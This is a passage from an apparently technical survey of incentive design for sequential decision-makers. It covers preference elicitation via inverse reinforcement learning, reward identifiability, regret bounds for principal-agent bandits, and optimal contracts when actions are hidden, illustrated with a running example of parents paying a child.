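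Grünbaum showed in a 1960 paper that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 per cent, on each side. This minimum share is one half for an interval and 4/9 for a triangle, and it falls towards 1/e as the number of dimensions grows. Each failure therefore leaves at most about 63 per cent of the remaining volume, and ten failures leave at most about 1 per cent of the original volume.

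Zhang and Parkes derive an upper limit on the number of rounds:

|S| log_b(Rmax/δ), where b = 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58.

In the example with 10⁵² boxes, the limit is about 263 rounds. It grows logarithmically with the number of boxes and only linearly with the number of states.

Computing the centroid exactly is very hard in high dimensions, but the principal can estimate it by sampling. A random walk through the set of possible rewards produces points spread evenly over it, and the principal guesses their average. Bertsimas and Vempala proved in 2004 that a number of samples proportional to |S| is enough for each cut to remove a constant fraction of the volume, slightly less than 1/e, with probability as close to 1 as desired. Finding a guess this way takes on the order of |S|⁶ operations, and the principal then solves one linear program to find the payments.

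The method is polynomial, but |S|⁶ is already a trillion for 100 states, and Zhang and Parkes doubted that it would scale well in practice.

### The two-sided slack heuristic

Zhang and Parkes therefore propose a rule that takes less computation, based on slack, the amount by which a reward satisfies an IRL constraint. If a guess satisfies the constraints from the agent's past behaviour with a lot of slack, many of the rewards around it are also possible. If the offer would induce the target policy with a lot of slack, a failure excludes many of the rewards around the guess. The principal wants both kinds of slack, so that a failure excludes many rewards that were still possible.

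The heuristic chooses the guess and the offer together to maximise

β − λ Σ |R̂(s)|,

where β is the smallest slack in any of the constraints, on either side. The second term penalises large rewards, because the principal could otherwise increase the slack simply by guessing a larger reward. For a target policy, this is a linear program. It has about 2t|S||A| constraints in round t, or 10,000 in the tenth round with 100 states and five actions.

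In the child's problem, a guess r̂ has a slack of 2r̂ − 1 on the agent's side, and an offer d has a slack of 0.5(1 + d) − r̂ on the target's side. If λ is small, the best choice is a guess of about 0.83 and an offer of 2, the most the budget allows. The heuristic saves rounds because the child accepts the first offer, but the parents pay 0.5 instead of 0.39.

The parents had one unknown and one place to pay, so they could have worked out that offering the maximum is the quickest test. With many states, the principal can't rely on this shortcut, because a larger payment in one state can draw the agent away from the target policy.

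In the value-based problem, the principal applies the idea in three stages, solving a mixed integer program at each. It first chooses a guess with as much slack as possible on the agent's side, then finds the highest value it can achieve under that guess. Finally, it finds the incentive that induces a policy with this value by the widest margin.

### Searching for the best value by halving

The logarithmic limit does not directly apply to the value-based problem, because the rewards that would allow an improvement may belong to different policies and together need not form a convex set. The volume argument is also incomplete, because a long, thin region can have a tiny volume and still contain the true reward. A small volume alone is therefore not enough reason for the principal to stop.

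In their 2009 framework for environment design, Zhang and colleagues address both problems. The principal tests whether it can achieve a threshold value, then raises the threshold if it succeeds and lowers it if it fails. Each new threshold is the midpoint of the remaining range. If the best and worst values are Gu and Gl, about log₂((Gu − Gl)/κ) thresholds are enough.

For the parents with a budget of 0.5, the values range from −1 to 2. With κ = 0.1, the first threshold is 0.55. Only "straight Home" would reach it, and the parents cannot afford that policy under any possible r, so they reject the threshold without making an offer. The next threshold is −0.175. They make the same two offers as before, get a value of 0.5 and stop, because an improvement of 0.1 would exceed the rejected threshold of 0.55.

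Zhang and colleagues weaken the cuts so that each test ends quickly. The principal excludes only the rewards beyond a boundary just next to the wrong guess, even if the agent's response would justify excluding more. If the threshold is achievable with twice the usual margin, a small box around the true reward then remains after every cut. The principal can therefore reject the threshold once the remaining volume is smaller than this box. The guarantee is weaker, because the result may fall short of what would be achievable with the usual margin.

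The logarithmic limit still holds only if the set of possible rewards stays convex after every cut. Zhang and colleagues show that it does when the agent solves a linear program with unknown costs and the principal wants one particular decision. Without convexity, the boxes still guarantee that the search ends, and if the list of possible rewards is finite, each failure removes at least one.

### How many rounds it took

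In experiments, the value-based method needed far fewer rounds than the theory allows. Zhang and Parkes tested it on the simulated walk home, with 6 to 16 states, γ = 0.7 and ε = κ = 0.01. They compared four ways of choosing the guess and the offer, with ten random problems for each setting and a limit of 50 rounds.

The two-sided slack heuristic needed fewer than 7 rounds on average at every problem size, including the rounds needed to prove that no better incentive existed. Choosing the guess that would give the highest value if correct, then maximising the slack on the target's side, also worked well. Maximising value without considering slack did badly on the smaller problems because the early offers neither induced a good policy nor ruled out much. Still, all four methods averaged fewer than 15 rounds on the larger problems.

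In the second simulation, an advertiser wanted a publisher to arrange the links on a website in a particular way. Zhang and Parkes used the linear program for a target policy and report an average of around 10 rounds for problems with up to 100 states.

In both simulations, the agents behaved exactly as the model assumes. With real people, each round would have to last long enough for them to settle into a new habit, and the principal would usually see only the situations they entered. Ten rounds could take months and provide less information than in the simulations. The simulations show only that a few well-chosen offers can be enough when the model is right.

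### What an observer can identify at best

Elicitation stops once the principal has the behaviour it wants, often long before it knows the reward. Other researchers have studied how much an observer could learn about the reward with unlimited observations. This depends on how the agent chooses and on what the observer can change.

| Agent | What the observer changes | What remains unknown about the reward |
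|---|---|---|
| strict optimiser | nothing | everything the IRL constraints leave open |
| strict optimiser | transitions | its overall scale and an added constant |
| strict optimiser | transitions and rewards | an added constant |
| entropy-regularised, known β | nothing | potential shaping |
| entropy-regularised, known β | transitions or discount factor | an added constant, if the changes are different enough |

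Adding a constant to the agent's reward does not affect its choices in a process that never ends, but the scale of the reward determines how large an incentive the principal must provide.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose any transitions. To find the agent's favourite state, the observer puts the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the agent's least favourite state in the same way.

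Next, the observer lets the agent choose, in each remaining state, between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 70% of the way from the worst to the best. The observer uses binary search to find the indifference point for all the states at once. The number of experiments is proportional to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε here is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 21 experiments are enough.

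Experiments that change only the transitions cannot reveal the scale of the agent's rewards, because an agent with rewards ten times as large would make the same choices under any transitions. For example, parents who could rebuild the streets at will but never offered a payment would learn how the child ranks every place and gamble, but not how much money would change the child's mind.

Adding known rewards removes this limitation. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the agent choose in every state between staying and moving to a reference state whose reward they set to zero. The observer adds a known amount to the unknown reward for staying. If the agent stays, the sum is at least zero. By adjusting the amounts in all the states at once, the observer can find rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 in seven demonstrations, regardless of the number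 of states.

These added rewards work like the payments in policy teaching, but the observer has much more freedom than the principal. The observer designs the environment, can add negative rewards and has no budget limit.

If the environment is fixed, some parts of the reward may remain hidden. For example, if the agent's actions don't affect which states it reaches, its behavior reveals nothing about their rewards. Amin and colleagues show that the accuracy of the learned reward depends on how much the states the agent visits differ between policies. A principal who can only pay for states in that same environment doesn't need the hidden parts, because they don't affect how the agent responds to any payment.

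They also study an observer who cannot choose the tasks and must act on a person's behalf. The observer encloses the possible rewards in an ellipsoid and acts as if the one at the centre were true. Whenever it does noticeably worse than the person would, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, and the observer cuts the ellipsoid through its centre. The number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε). If the person demonstrates only single paths instead of revealing how often the best policy visits each state, the bound grows roughly with 1/ε², which is 10,000 for an error ε of 0.01.

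### Agents whose mistakes are informative

An agent that sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more about its reward than one that always takes the best action. An entropy-regularised agent chooses actions with probabilities that depend on Q/β, so an observer can calculate the differences in Q from those probabilities. If β is 0.1 and the agent takes one of two actions 8 per cent of the time, that action is worth about 0.24 less than the other. The observer has to know β, because doubling both β and all the rewards would leave the behaviour unchanged.

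Even then, behaviour in one environment is consistent with many possible rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that the observer can identify rewards for state-action pairs only up to potential shaping. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s, a, s′) Φ(s′) to the reward for taking action a in s.

Suppose Φ is 1 for lingering in the Park and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.5, the child loses 0.5 when it enters the lingering state. It then gains 1 if it leaves at once, or 0.5 in every period if it stays forever. Either gain is worth 1 on arrival, which discounts to 0.5 one period earlier and exactly cancels the loss. The child's choices therefore stay the same, and the principal cannot tell whether the shaping is there, however much data it collects from this environment.

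If the principal adds the same payments to the original and the shaped reward, the two still lead to the same behaviour. The principal can therefore choose payments without knowing which reward the agent has, as long as the transitions stay the same. If the transitions change, the gains and losses from shaping may no longer cancel, and the two rewards may lead to different behaviour.

The same change in transitions can resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Some environments are more useful than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids where a reward learned in the first also works in the second, but a reward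 learned in the second can fail in the first.

### Choosing which environments to try

An observer can rarely choose transitions freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only add walls to a maze. In their ten-by-ten grid, the agent's reward was 10 in one square, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere. Observing the agent in a single maze left an error of more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings. They propose choosing each new maze so that even the least informative response rules out as many candidate rewards as possible. This greedy method needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan.

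*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also chooses environments to elicit rewards, and designs new ones as observations come in. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the first guarantees on how many demonstrations are needed when choosing environments this way. Their observer has a fixed list of environments and wants a reward that predicts good behaviour in all of them. It first tries each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then chooses the environment whose demonstrations would be most informative about the parts that are still uncertain.

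After this first phase, the loss from using the learned reward falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. In an environment outside the list, a further error may remain. If that environment depends on a combination of rewards that none of the listed environments reveals, more demonstrations do not help, and the observer needs a different list.

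In a test with 100 random mazes, an observer that chose mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that tried the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the initial phase was slower, which suggests that less preparation is needed than the theory requires. The observer often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. In such a maze, an entropy-regularised agent moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same to it.

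Villin and colleagues tested only small problems in which the observer knew the agent's β. If the observer has the wrong β, their guarantee includes an additional error.

Sometimes the observer cannot identify the reward, whatever it does. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a leader who observes a follower's responses. If the follower's reward depends on d unknown numbers and the follower has d actions or fewer, its responses to a fixed strategy of the leader cannot determine all d numbers. The paper therefore looks for a reward that approximately predicts the follower's best responses, even if it is not the true reward. Zhang and Parkes's principal needs to know even less about the reward, because it can stop after a single offer if the agent responds with the target policy.

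## Making offers to an agent of uncertain type

Elicitation is designed to reach the right behaviour in few rounds, regardless of what the principal spends on the way. But a principal who makes repeated offers to the same agent loses something with every refusal and every overpayment. The principal may also start out knowing more about the agent than the bounds on the agent's reward. For example, a shop may know from past sales that its customers fall into a few types, each with its own reward function, and roughly how common each type is.

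Suppose the parents know that the child's reward for each period of lingering is either 1 or 1.4. To get the child to follow "Park, then Home", they must pay just above 1 at Home if the reward is 1, and just above 1.8 if it is 1.4. The higher offer works for both types, but it overpays the less demanding child by about 0.8, or 0.2 when discounted to School.

### Offers that must work for every type

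Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, study this requirement in a general MDP and call it the behaviour modification problem. The principal knows the reward function of every type on a finite list, but not which type it faces. It wants the agent, whatever its type, to reach one of several target states with the highest possible probability. Among the offers that achieve this, it seeks those with the lowest worst-case cost, which is the expected total payment to the most expensive type. The principal has no budget limit and pays for an action only when the agent takes it. The agent is myopic, so at each step it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and payment.

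Finding offers that work is easy. For each action, the principal calculates the highest payment that any type demands:

C(s, a) = max over types θ of [max R_θ(s, a′) − R_θ(s, a) + ε], where the inner maximum runs over the actions a′.

The principal chooses a policy that reaches the target, and then pays the agent these amounts for the policy's actions. Every type of agent follows the same path, and the principal often pays too much.

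An example with a shop and three types of customer shows how the principal can do better. The shop wants to sell four products, one at a time, for the smallest total discount. Each type regards a different product as the natural partner of product 1. Once customers own product 1, they will buy its partner at a discount just above 1, but they need a discount of 2 to buy either of the other two products. The best plan is to discount all three remaining products by just over 1. Each type then buys a different product, which reveals the customer's type and lets the shop adjust its later discounts. Selling all three types the same second product would require a discount of 2.

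Such plans are hard to find in general, even if the principal restricts itself to fixed offers, which depend only on the current state and action. A computer can quickly work out how each type would respond to a given schedule of fixed offers and what the schedule would cost, but Savas and colleagues prove that finding the best schedule is NP-complete, even if every action has a certain outcome. Their proof translates the travelling salesman problem, that of finding the shortest path through a set of cities, into a problem of choosing offers. Each type will move to the final city at the normal price from only one of the other cities, and demands a prohibitive payment to move there from anywhere else. The principal doesn't know which city that is, so a cheap schedule has to lead the agent from city to city, through all of them if necessary, until it accepts. The problem remains NP-complete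 even if the principal can pay for only one action in each state.

Offers that depend on the whole history can be cheaper, but finding the best ones is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and its hardest problems are probably harder than any NP-complete problem. The proof starts from a logical formula whose clauses must all be true. The principal sets every other variable by paying the agent to take a "true" or a "false" branch, and coin tosses set the variables in between. Each type represents one clause, and an agent can reach the target at an acceptable cost only if its clause becomes true. Since the principal doesn't know the type, it has to make all the clauses true. The right payment may depend on the result of every earlier toss, and the number of possible histories doubles with each toss.

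The difficulty disappears if one type is dominant, meaning that it demands at least as much as any other type for every action in every state. Offers that persuade the dominant type also persuade every other type, and no other type costs the principal more. The principal can therefore plan as if it faced the dominant type, using the linear programs for a known reward. In the family example, the child with a lingering reward of 1.4 is the dominant type, since any payment at Home between 1.8 and 5 also works for the other child.

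In their larger example, Savas and colleagues divide Austin into 54 regions and have a ridesharing company pay a driver to cross the city. The driver may dislike distance, congestion, or both, and none of these three types is dominant. Without payment, all three stay where they are, so the company can't tell them apart by watching. A mixed integer program for the best fixed offers ran out of memory after six hours. A local search found a solution in 26 minutes, at no more than 1.52 times the lowest possible cost. The researchers could calculate this limit because a principal who doesn't know the type can never have a lower worst-case cost than one who does.

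Assuming the agent is myopic simplifies the mathematics but changes the payments needed. At School, both directions give the child the same immediate reward, so a myopic child would go straight Home for a tiny payment, while a child who looks ahead would demand much more. Savas and colleagues show that the problem is no easier when the agent plans N steps at a time. Their methods still apply if the principal adds a step counter to every state, which multiplies the number of states by N, and announces the offers for N steps together. But the principal can no longer identify a dominant type by comparing immediate rewards, since one type may object to an action only because of what it would miss later.

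### Trying a lower offer first

A principal who cares only about the worst case would offer the child 1.8 every week and never find out whether 1 would have been enough. Parents who think the child is probably the less demanding type might prefer to try 1 first.

Suppose the parents again value the child's arrival Home at 4 and each period in the Park at −1. If they offer 1.8, they get 0.05 a week after payment. If they offer 1, they get 0.25 if the child accepts and −1 if it lingers. Trying 1 first therefore gains them 0.2 every week if the child is the less demanding type. Otherwise, they lose 1.05 once and then switch to 1.8. If both types are equally likely, trying 1 first is worthwhile when at least six weeks remain.

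Reddi and Brunskill's *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012) solves a general version of this problem. In each round, the agent takes a default action unless the principal pays it enough to take an alternative. In one example, a landlord pays a tenant's heating bill and offers the tenant money to choose a lower temperature setting. The agent has a fixed threshold for each alternative, the lowest payment it will accept. The principal starts with a probability for every combination of thresholds and minimises its expected total cost, including payments, over H rounds.

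The principal's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision maker cannot see the state and has to act on probabilities. Here the hidden state is the agent's thresholds, and the principal observes only whether the agent accepts. The usual way to solve a POMDP is to turn it into an MDP whose states are the decision maker's possible beliefs. In general there are infinitely many possible beliefs, which makes POMDPs very hard to solve.

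Incentive Decision Processes are much easier because each answer cuts off part of the range of possible thresholds. Suppose there is one alternative, the principal can choose among K payment levels, and the threshold lies between levels i and j. When the principal offers level k, the range becomes i to k if the agent accepts and k + 1 to j if it refuses. The relative probabilities within the remaining range stay the same, so its endpoints fully describe the principal's belief. There are only K(K + 1)/2 possible ranges, or 55 for ten levels. The general bound for POMDPs without randomness in the transitions or observations would allow about 26 billion belief states.

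The range never grows, so the principal never returns to an earlier belief and can calculate the value of each range once, starting with the smallest. For an infinite horizon, this requires on the order of K³ operations. There is always an optimal plan in which the principal does all its experimenting at the beginning and then repeats one offer.

With N alternatives, the number of beliefs grows to the order of K^(2N). Reddi and Brunskill therefore propose an approximation that considers the alternatives in order, beginning with the one that costs the principal least before payments. The principal must find the threshold for one alternative before it makes offers for the next, though it can stop at any point and keep the best offer so far. This reduces the number of states to the order of N²K³, although updating the probabilities can still take K^N operations. The expected cost exceeds the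 optimum by at most

Σ (δ_k − δ_1) + N(c_default − c_1),

where δ_k is the k-th payment level, the sum runs over all K levels, and c_default and c_1 are the principal's costs for the default action and the cheapest alternative.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks as the horizon grows. In one simulation, with three alternatives and five payment levels, the bound is 7 and the default action costs 2 per round, so the guarantee is weak for short horizons. The approximation still did about as well as the optimal plan at every horizon tested.

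The simulations also included two simpler methods. A greedy principal, which always made the offer with the lowest expected cost in the current round, was close to optimal over short horizons but fell behind over longer ones because it learned too little. A principal that identified every threshold before choosing the best offer fell behind over short horizons because it spent too long learning. The simulations drew every agent from the principal's prior, so the results don't show what happens when that prior is wrong.

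Reddi and Brunskill also allow the agent's preferences to drift. With one alternative, K levels and at most L changes, each of which moves the threshold by a fixed amount or leaves it unchanged, the number of beliefs is on the order of K^(2(L+1)). For ten levels and at most two changes, that is on the order of a million.

### Learning without a list or a prior

A principal with neither a list of types nor a prior can learn by minimising regret. Regret is how much more the principal could have earned, after payments, by making the best offers from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round falls towards zero.

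Most of this work uses a multi-armed bandit model, in which the agent chooses among the same n actions in every round and its choices don't affect later rounds. The principal sees which action the agent takes and receives a random reward of its own, but never sees the agent's reward. For each action, the principal has to learn its own average reward and the lowest payment that makes the agent choose that action.

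In *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023), the principal keeps every estimate of the agent's rewards that is consistent with the agent's past choices, much as elicitation does with the IRL constraints. The principal sometimes makes random offers to learn more. Otherwise, it picks one of the remaining estimates, calculates which action is most profitable to induce, and adds a safety margin to the payment. Over time, it makes fewer random offers and reduces the margin. Regret grows as √(T log T), but its constant factor can grow exponentially with the number of actions, because when there are many actions, random offers rarely provide a useful comparison between the two that matter.

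Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* by learning the payments and the principal's own rewards separately. The principal finds the lowest payment that induces each action by binary search, halving the range with each offer. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the searches take 140 rounds and find each payment to within 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The principal then runs any standard bandit algorithm on its own rewards minus these payments. With n actions and T rounds, the regret is on the order of √(nT log T), which is close to the best possible, and it is logarithmic in T if the best action beats the others by a fixed amount. When each action is described by d features and the available actions change from round to round, a related method has regret on the order of d√T log T.

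Both methods assume that the agent knows its average rewards and always takes the best action after payment. In *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023), the agent, like the principal, doesn't know these rewards, and it sometimes tries other actions. Liu and Ratliff point out in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) that this agent still takes the truly best action whenever it isn't exploring. Their own agent chooses actions using the average of the rewards it has received so far. The payment it requires therefore changes as it gains experience, and the result of an earlier search for that payment may no longer be accurate. Their principal occasionally pays the agent to take unprofitable actions to make later searches easier.

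*Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret can grow in proportion to T if a different agent may arrive in each round, even with two types and three actions. In the paper's example, the actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the principal. One type, which arrives 40 per cent of the time, takes the action worth 0 unless the principal pays it Δ for the action worth 1, where Δ is between 0.7 and 0.71. The other type takes the action worth 0.5 unless the payment for the action worth 1 exceeds Δ.

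If the principal offers exactly Δ, only the first type switches, and the principal earns at least 0.416 per round on average. If it offers slightly less, neither type switches and it earns 0.3. If it offers slightly more, both switch, and it earns at most 0.3 because it also pays the second type, which it would rather leave alone. To earn the higher amount, the principal would have to learn Δ exactly, and no finite number of offers guarantees this. It can avoid the problem if it knows how each type responds, even without knowing which type will arrive next, or if responses change gradually with the payment.

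| Method | What it assumes about the agent | Growth of regret, up to constants and some logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Dogan and colleagues | knows its rewards and takes the best action | √T |
| Scheid and colleagues | the same, with rewards between 0 and 1 | √(nT) |
| *When the Agent Learns Too* | explores less and less, otherwise takes the truly best action | T^(11/12) |
| Liu and Ratliff | the same | √(nT) |
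| Liu and Ratliff | relies on its own averages and never explores | √(nT) |
| Liu and Ratliff | relies on its own averages and explores less and less | n^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Liu and colleagues | one of k types with known responses, in any order | the smaller of √(kT log n) and k√T |
| Liu and colleagues | one of several types whose responses change gradually, in any order | n^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

These differences matter over realistic periods. Dogan and colleagues simulate a healthcare provider that pays a patient to take statins, making a new offer every week from age 40 to age 80, or about 2,100 rounds. For this T, √T is 46, T^(2/3) is 164 and T^(11/12) is 1,110. Ignoring constants, the last figure corresponds to an average loss of more than half a unit per week.

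Some regret bounds don't count payments. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents who have unknown costs and choose a quantity, such as how much electricity to use. The planner alternates between random incentives and incentives based on its current estimates. Regret grows as T^γ log T, where the planner can set γ as low as 2/3. This regret measures only the squared distance between the agents' behaviour and the desired behaviour, so a planner could keep it low and still spend a great deal.

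### Agents that refuse on purpose

All these methods assume that the agent ignores the effect of its choices on future offers. Reddi and Brunskill prove that an agent has no reason to misrepresent its preferences in a single round, but may gain from doing so over two or more rounds if the principal raises its offer after a refusal. The less demanding child, for example, loses almost nothing by refusing an offer just above 1, and gains 0.2 in every later week if the parents then switch to 1.8.

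Dogan and colleagues give a similar example with four actions. An honest agent receives 2.1 for the action the principal wants, which leaves the principal with 5.9. If the agent consistently acts as if its favourite action were worth 7.8 instead of 6, the payment rises to 3.9 and the principal keeps 4.1. The principal's regret may still look small, because the offers are nearly the best ones for the rewards the agent pretends to have. Dogan and colleagues consider such behaviour unlikely because the agent would need to know the principal's rewards and method to gain the most from it, though the child needs to know only that its parents raise their offer after a refusal.

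Research on repeated sales suggests that a principal's ability to learn an agent's type depends heavily on the agent's patience. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013), a seller offers the same buyer a price in every round. The seller can learn to price well if the buyer discounts the future, but not in general if the buyer is fully patient. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives a theorem showing that the seller's regret can be at least one twelfth of the sum of the buyer's discount weights. For a buyer who doesn't discount, this is T/12 over T rounds, so the average loss per round doesn't shrink to zero. *Learning to Lead* uses the agent's impatience by delaying the principal's response to what it learns, so that any gain from a false report comes late. This achieves regret of about √T even when the principal cannot see the agent's actions.

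### Robust, Bayesian or regret-based offers

A robust offer, one that works for every type on the principal's list of possible types, makes sense when a refusal would be very harmful or the principal has only a few chances to make an offer. The principal needs a reliable list but no probabilities, and overpays little if the types demand similar amounts. A single type that demands far more than the others can make the offer very expensive, however unlikely that type is.

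If the principal has a credible prior, it can use a Bayesian plan such as Reddi and Brunskill's to weigh the possible savings against the loss from a refusal. The prior matters most when time is short. With ten weeks left, the parents should try the lower offer if they think there is at least a 35 per cent chance the child is the less demanding type. With a year left, a 10 per cent chance is enough. Over long periods, almost any prior leads to some experimentation, and a regret-based method becomes attractive because it needs no prior.

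Regret-based methods work best when the agent repeatedly makes the same choice among a few actions. A principal could apply them to an MDP by treating every policy as a separate action, as the parents do when they compare whole walks home. But even a small MDP can have trillions of policies. With that many, a bound that grows with √n is useless, and the principal needs a list of types or some other knowledge of how the agent's rewards in different states are related.

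If the agent is patient enough to refuse an acceptable offer in order to get a higher one, experimenting may be worse than committing to a single offer. A patient child of the less demanding type would turn down 1 in the first week and collect 1.8 from then on, so the parents would lose a week and save nothing. They would do better to commit at the start to offering 1 if they are more than 84 per cent sure that the child is the less demanding type, and 1.8 otherwise.

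## Writing contracts when actions are hidden

So far, the principal has been able to see what the agent does, even without knowing the agent's reward. Often the principal sees only the result. A firm, for example, sees whether a project succeeds but not how hard anyone worked on it. The principal then has to write a contract that pays for outcomes instead of actions. This usually costs more, because an agent that does nothing may still be paid for a lucky outcome.

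### The price of not seeing

Suppose studying costs the child 1 in lost free time and leads to a pass with probability 0.8. A child who doesn't study bears no cost and passes with probability 0.4. If the parents promise t for a pass, the child studies when

0.8t − 1 ≥ 0.4t,

so t must be at least 2.5. The child collects the prize with probability 0.8, so the parents pay 2 on average. If they could watch the child study, they could pay 1 for it directly. The difference is a surplus they have to leave to the child, who could earn 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 on average without opening a book.

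Studying is a hidden action here. The parents' contract is incentive compatible, which means the action they want is the child's best choice under the contract. It is also individually rational, which means the child does at least as well by accepting it as by refusing. This holds automatically in the example because the child can accept the offer and then do nothing. The contract also satisfies limited liability, the ban on punishments.

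Limited liability makes the contract expensive. If the parents could collect a fine of 1 for a fail, they could lower the prize to 1.5. The gap between passing and failing would still be 2.5, but the average payment would be 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1, the same as if they had watched.

The surplus also affects which actions are worth paying for. Suppose a pass is worth 4 to the parents. Studying raises the probability of a pass by 0.4, so it is worth 1.6 to them. That is more than studying costs the child but less than the 2 they would have to pay, so they offer nothing. The contract is worthwhile only if a pass is worth at least 5 to them, whereas 2.5 would be enough if they could see the child study.

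If effort costs c and raises the probability of success from q to p, the prize must be at least c/(p − q), so the average payment is at least pc/(p − q). For example, if a child who didn't study passed with probability 0.7, the parents would have to pay 8 on average. No prize would work if studying made no difference to the result, and payments based on states have the same limitation.

With more actions and outcomes, the principal solves one linear program for each action to find the cheapest contract that makes the agent prefer that action to all the others. The principal then compares the actions by subtracting each one's payment from its expected benefit.

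### Contracts over several steps

In an MDP, the outcome of an action is the next state, so a contract promises a payment for each state the agent might reach next. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* finds the contracts by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it solves a linear program for every state and action, accounting for both the payments and the agent's expected earnings from the next state onwards. The principal then picks the action that leaves it best off after payment. This takes polynomial time, since the number of linear programs is the number of steps times states times actions.

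The agent's later surplus affects what the principal has to pay now. Suppose there may be a second test like the first, for which the parents will again offer 2.5, leaving the child a surplus of 1. There is no discounting.

| When the child takes the second test | Prize needed for passing the first |
|---|---|
| always | 2.5 |
| only after a pass | 1.5 |
| only after a fail | 3.5 |

If only those who pass the first test can take the second, the surplus from the second test is part of the reward for passing the first. If the second test is a resit for those who failed, that surplus rewards failing, so the prize for passing the first test has to be larger to offset it.

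When actions are hidden, a generous contract in one state can raise or lower the cost of influencing the agent's choice in an earlier state. This problem does not arise when the principal can see actions and pay for them, because it can then set a separate payment for each action.

### Why a contract may need a memory

The principal can use this connection to save money if it can make later payments depend on earlier behaviour. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two tasks.

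The first task costs the agent 0.25 and is worth 1 to the principal, who can tell from the next state whether the agent did it. Either way, the agent then moves to the second task, where success is worth 2. Careful work on the second task costs 0.5 and always succeeds, while careless work costs 0.125 and succeeds half the time. To make careful work at least as good for the agent as careless work, the principal must pay at least 0.75 for success, which leaves the agent a surplus of at least 0.25.

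A Markovian contract depends only on the current state and step. The best one pays 0.25 for the first task and 0.75 for the second, so the principal keeps 2 of the total value of 3. A contract that depends on history can pay nothing for the first task and offer the 0.75 only to an agent that completed it. The agent does the first task because the later surplus exactly covers that task's cost, and the principal keeps 2.25.

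This works only if the agent believes the threat. If the agent skipped the first task, the principal would still want careful work on the second and would be tempted to offer the 0.75 after all. An agent that expected this would skip the first task.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the principal's contract is optimal for the principal in every state, including states the agent should never reach. This rules out threats the principal would not want to carry out. In the paper's example, the agent acts twice, each time choosing between a costly action that leads to a good outcome with probability 0.9 and a free action that does so with probability 0.1. Without threats, the principal earns 1 in total. If it can commit to paying nothing in the second round after a bad outcome in the first, it earns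 1.04.

But an agent that takes the costly action still gets the bad outcome one time in ten, and both parties then miss out on a useful second contract. Ivanov and colleagues consider the equilibrium without threats more practical, especially for agents that make mistakes while they learn.

Working backwards also produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The example from Ivanov and colleagues shows that a principal whose threats the agent believes can do better, although *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* presents its result as the best policy a principal can commit to.

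Bollini and colleagues prove that, for a principal that can commit, contracts with memory are easier to compute than Markovian ones. Finding a Markovian contract within some fixed percentage of the best one is NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can come as close as desired to the best contract with memory.

Their hardness proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each link becomes a state from which the agent can move, at a cost, to either of the link's endpoints. A surplus at an endpoint gives the agent a reason to move there. But the agent can also arrive at an endpoint by chance, and under a Markovian contract the principal has to pay the surplus then too. The principal therefore wants to leave a surplus at as few endpoints as possible while giving the agent a reason to move from every link. With a contract that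 has memory, the principal can pay the surplus only when the agent chose to move to the endpoint.

### Replacing the history with a promise

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the principal cannot list a contract for each one. Bollini and colleagues replace the history with a single number, the promise, which is the total utility the agent can expect from the current step on if it follows the principal's recommendations. In their example, the promise at the second task is 0.25 if the agent completed the first task and 0 otherwise. To choose its next contract, the principal needs to know only the state, the step and the promise.

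After each step, a rule sets the next promise based on the current promise, the contract, the recommended action and the new state. The promises must be honest, meaning that the current promise equals what the agent expects to earn in this step plus the average next promise. The recommended action must also give the agent at least as high a total as any other action. Bollini and colleagues prove that some honest contract of this form is as good for the principal as any contract that uses the whole history.

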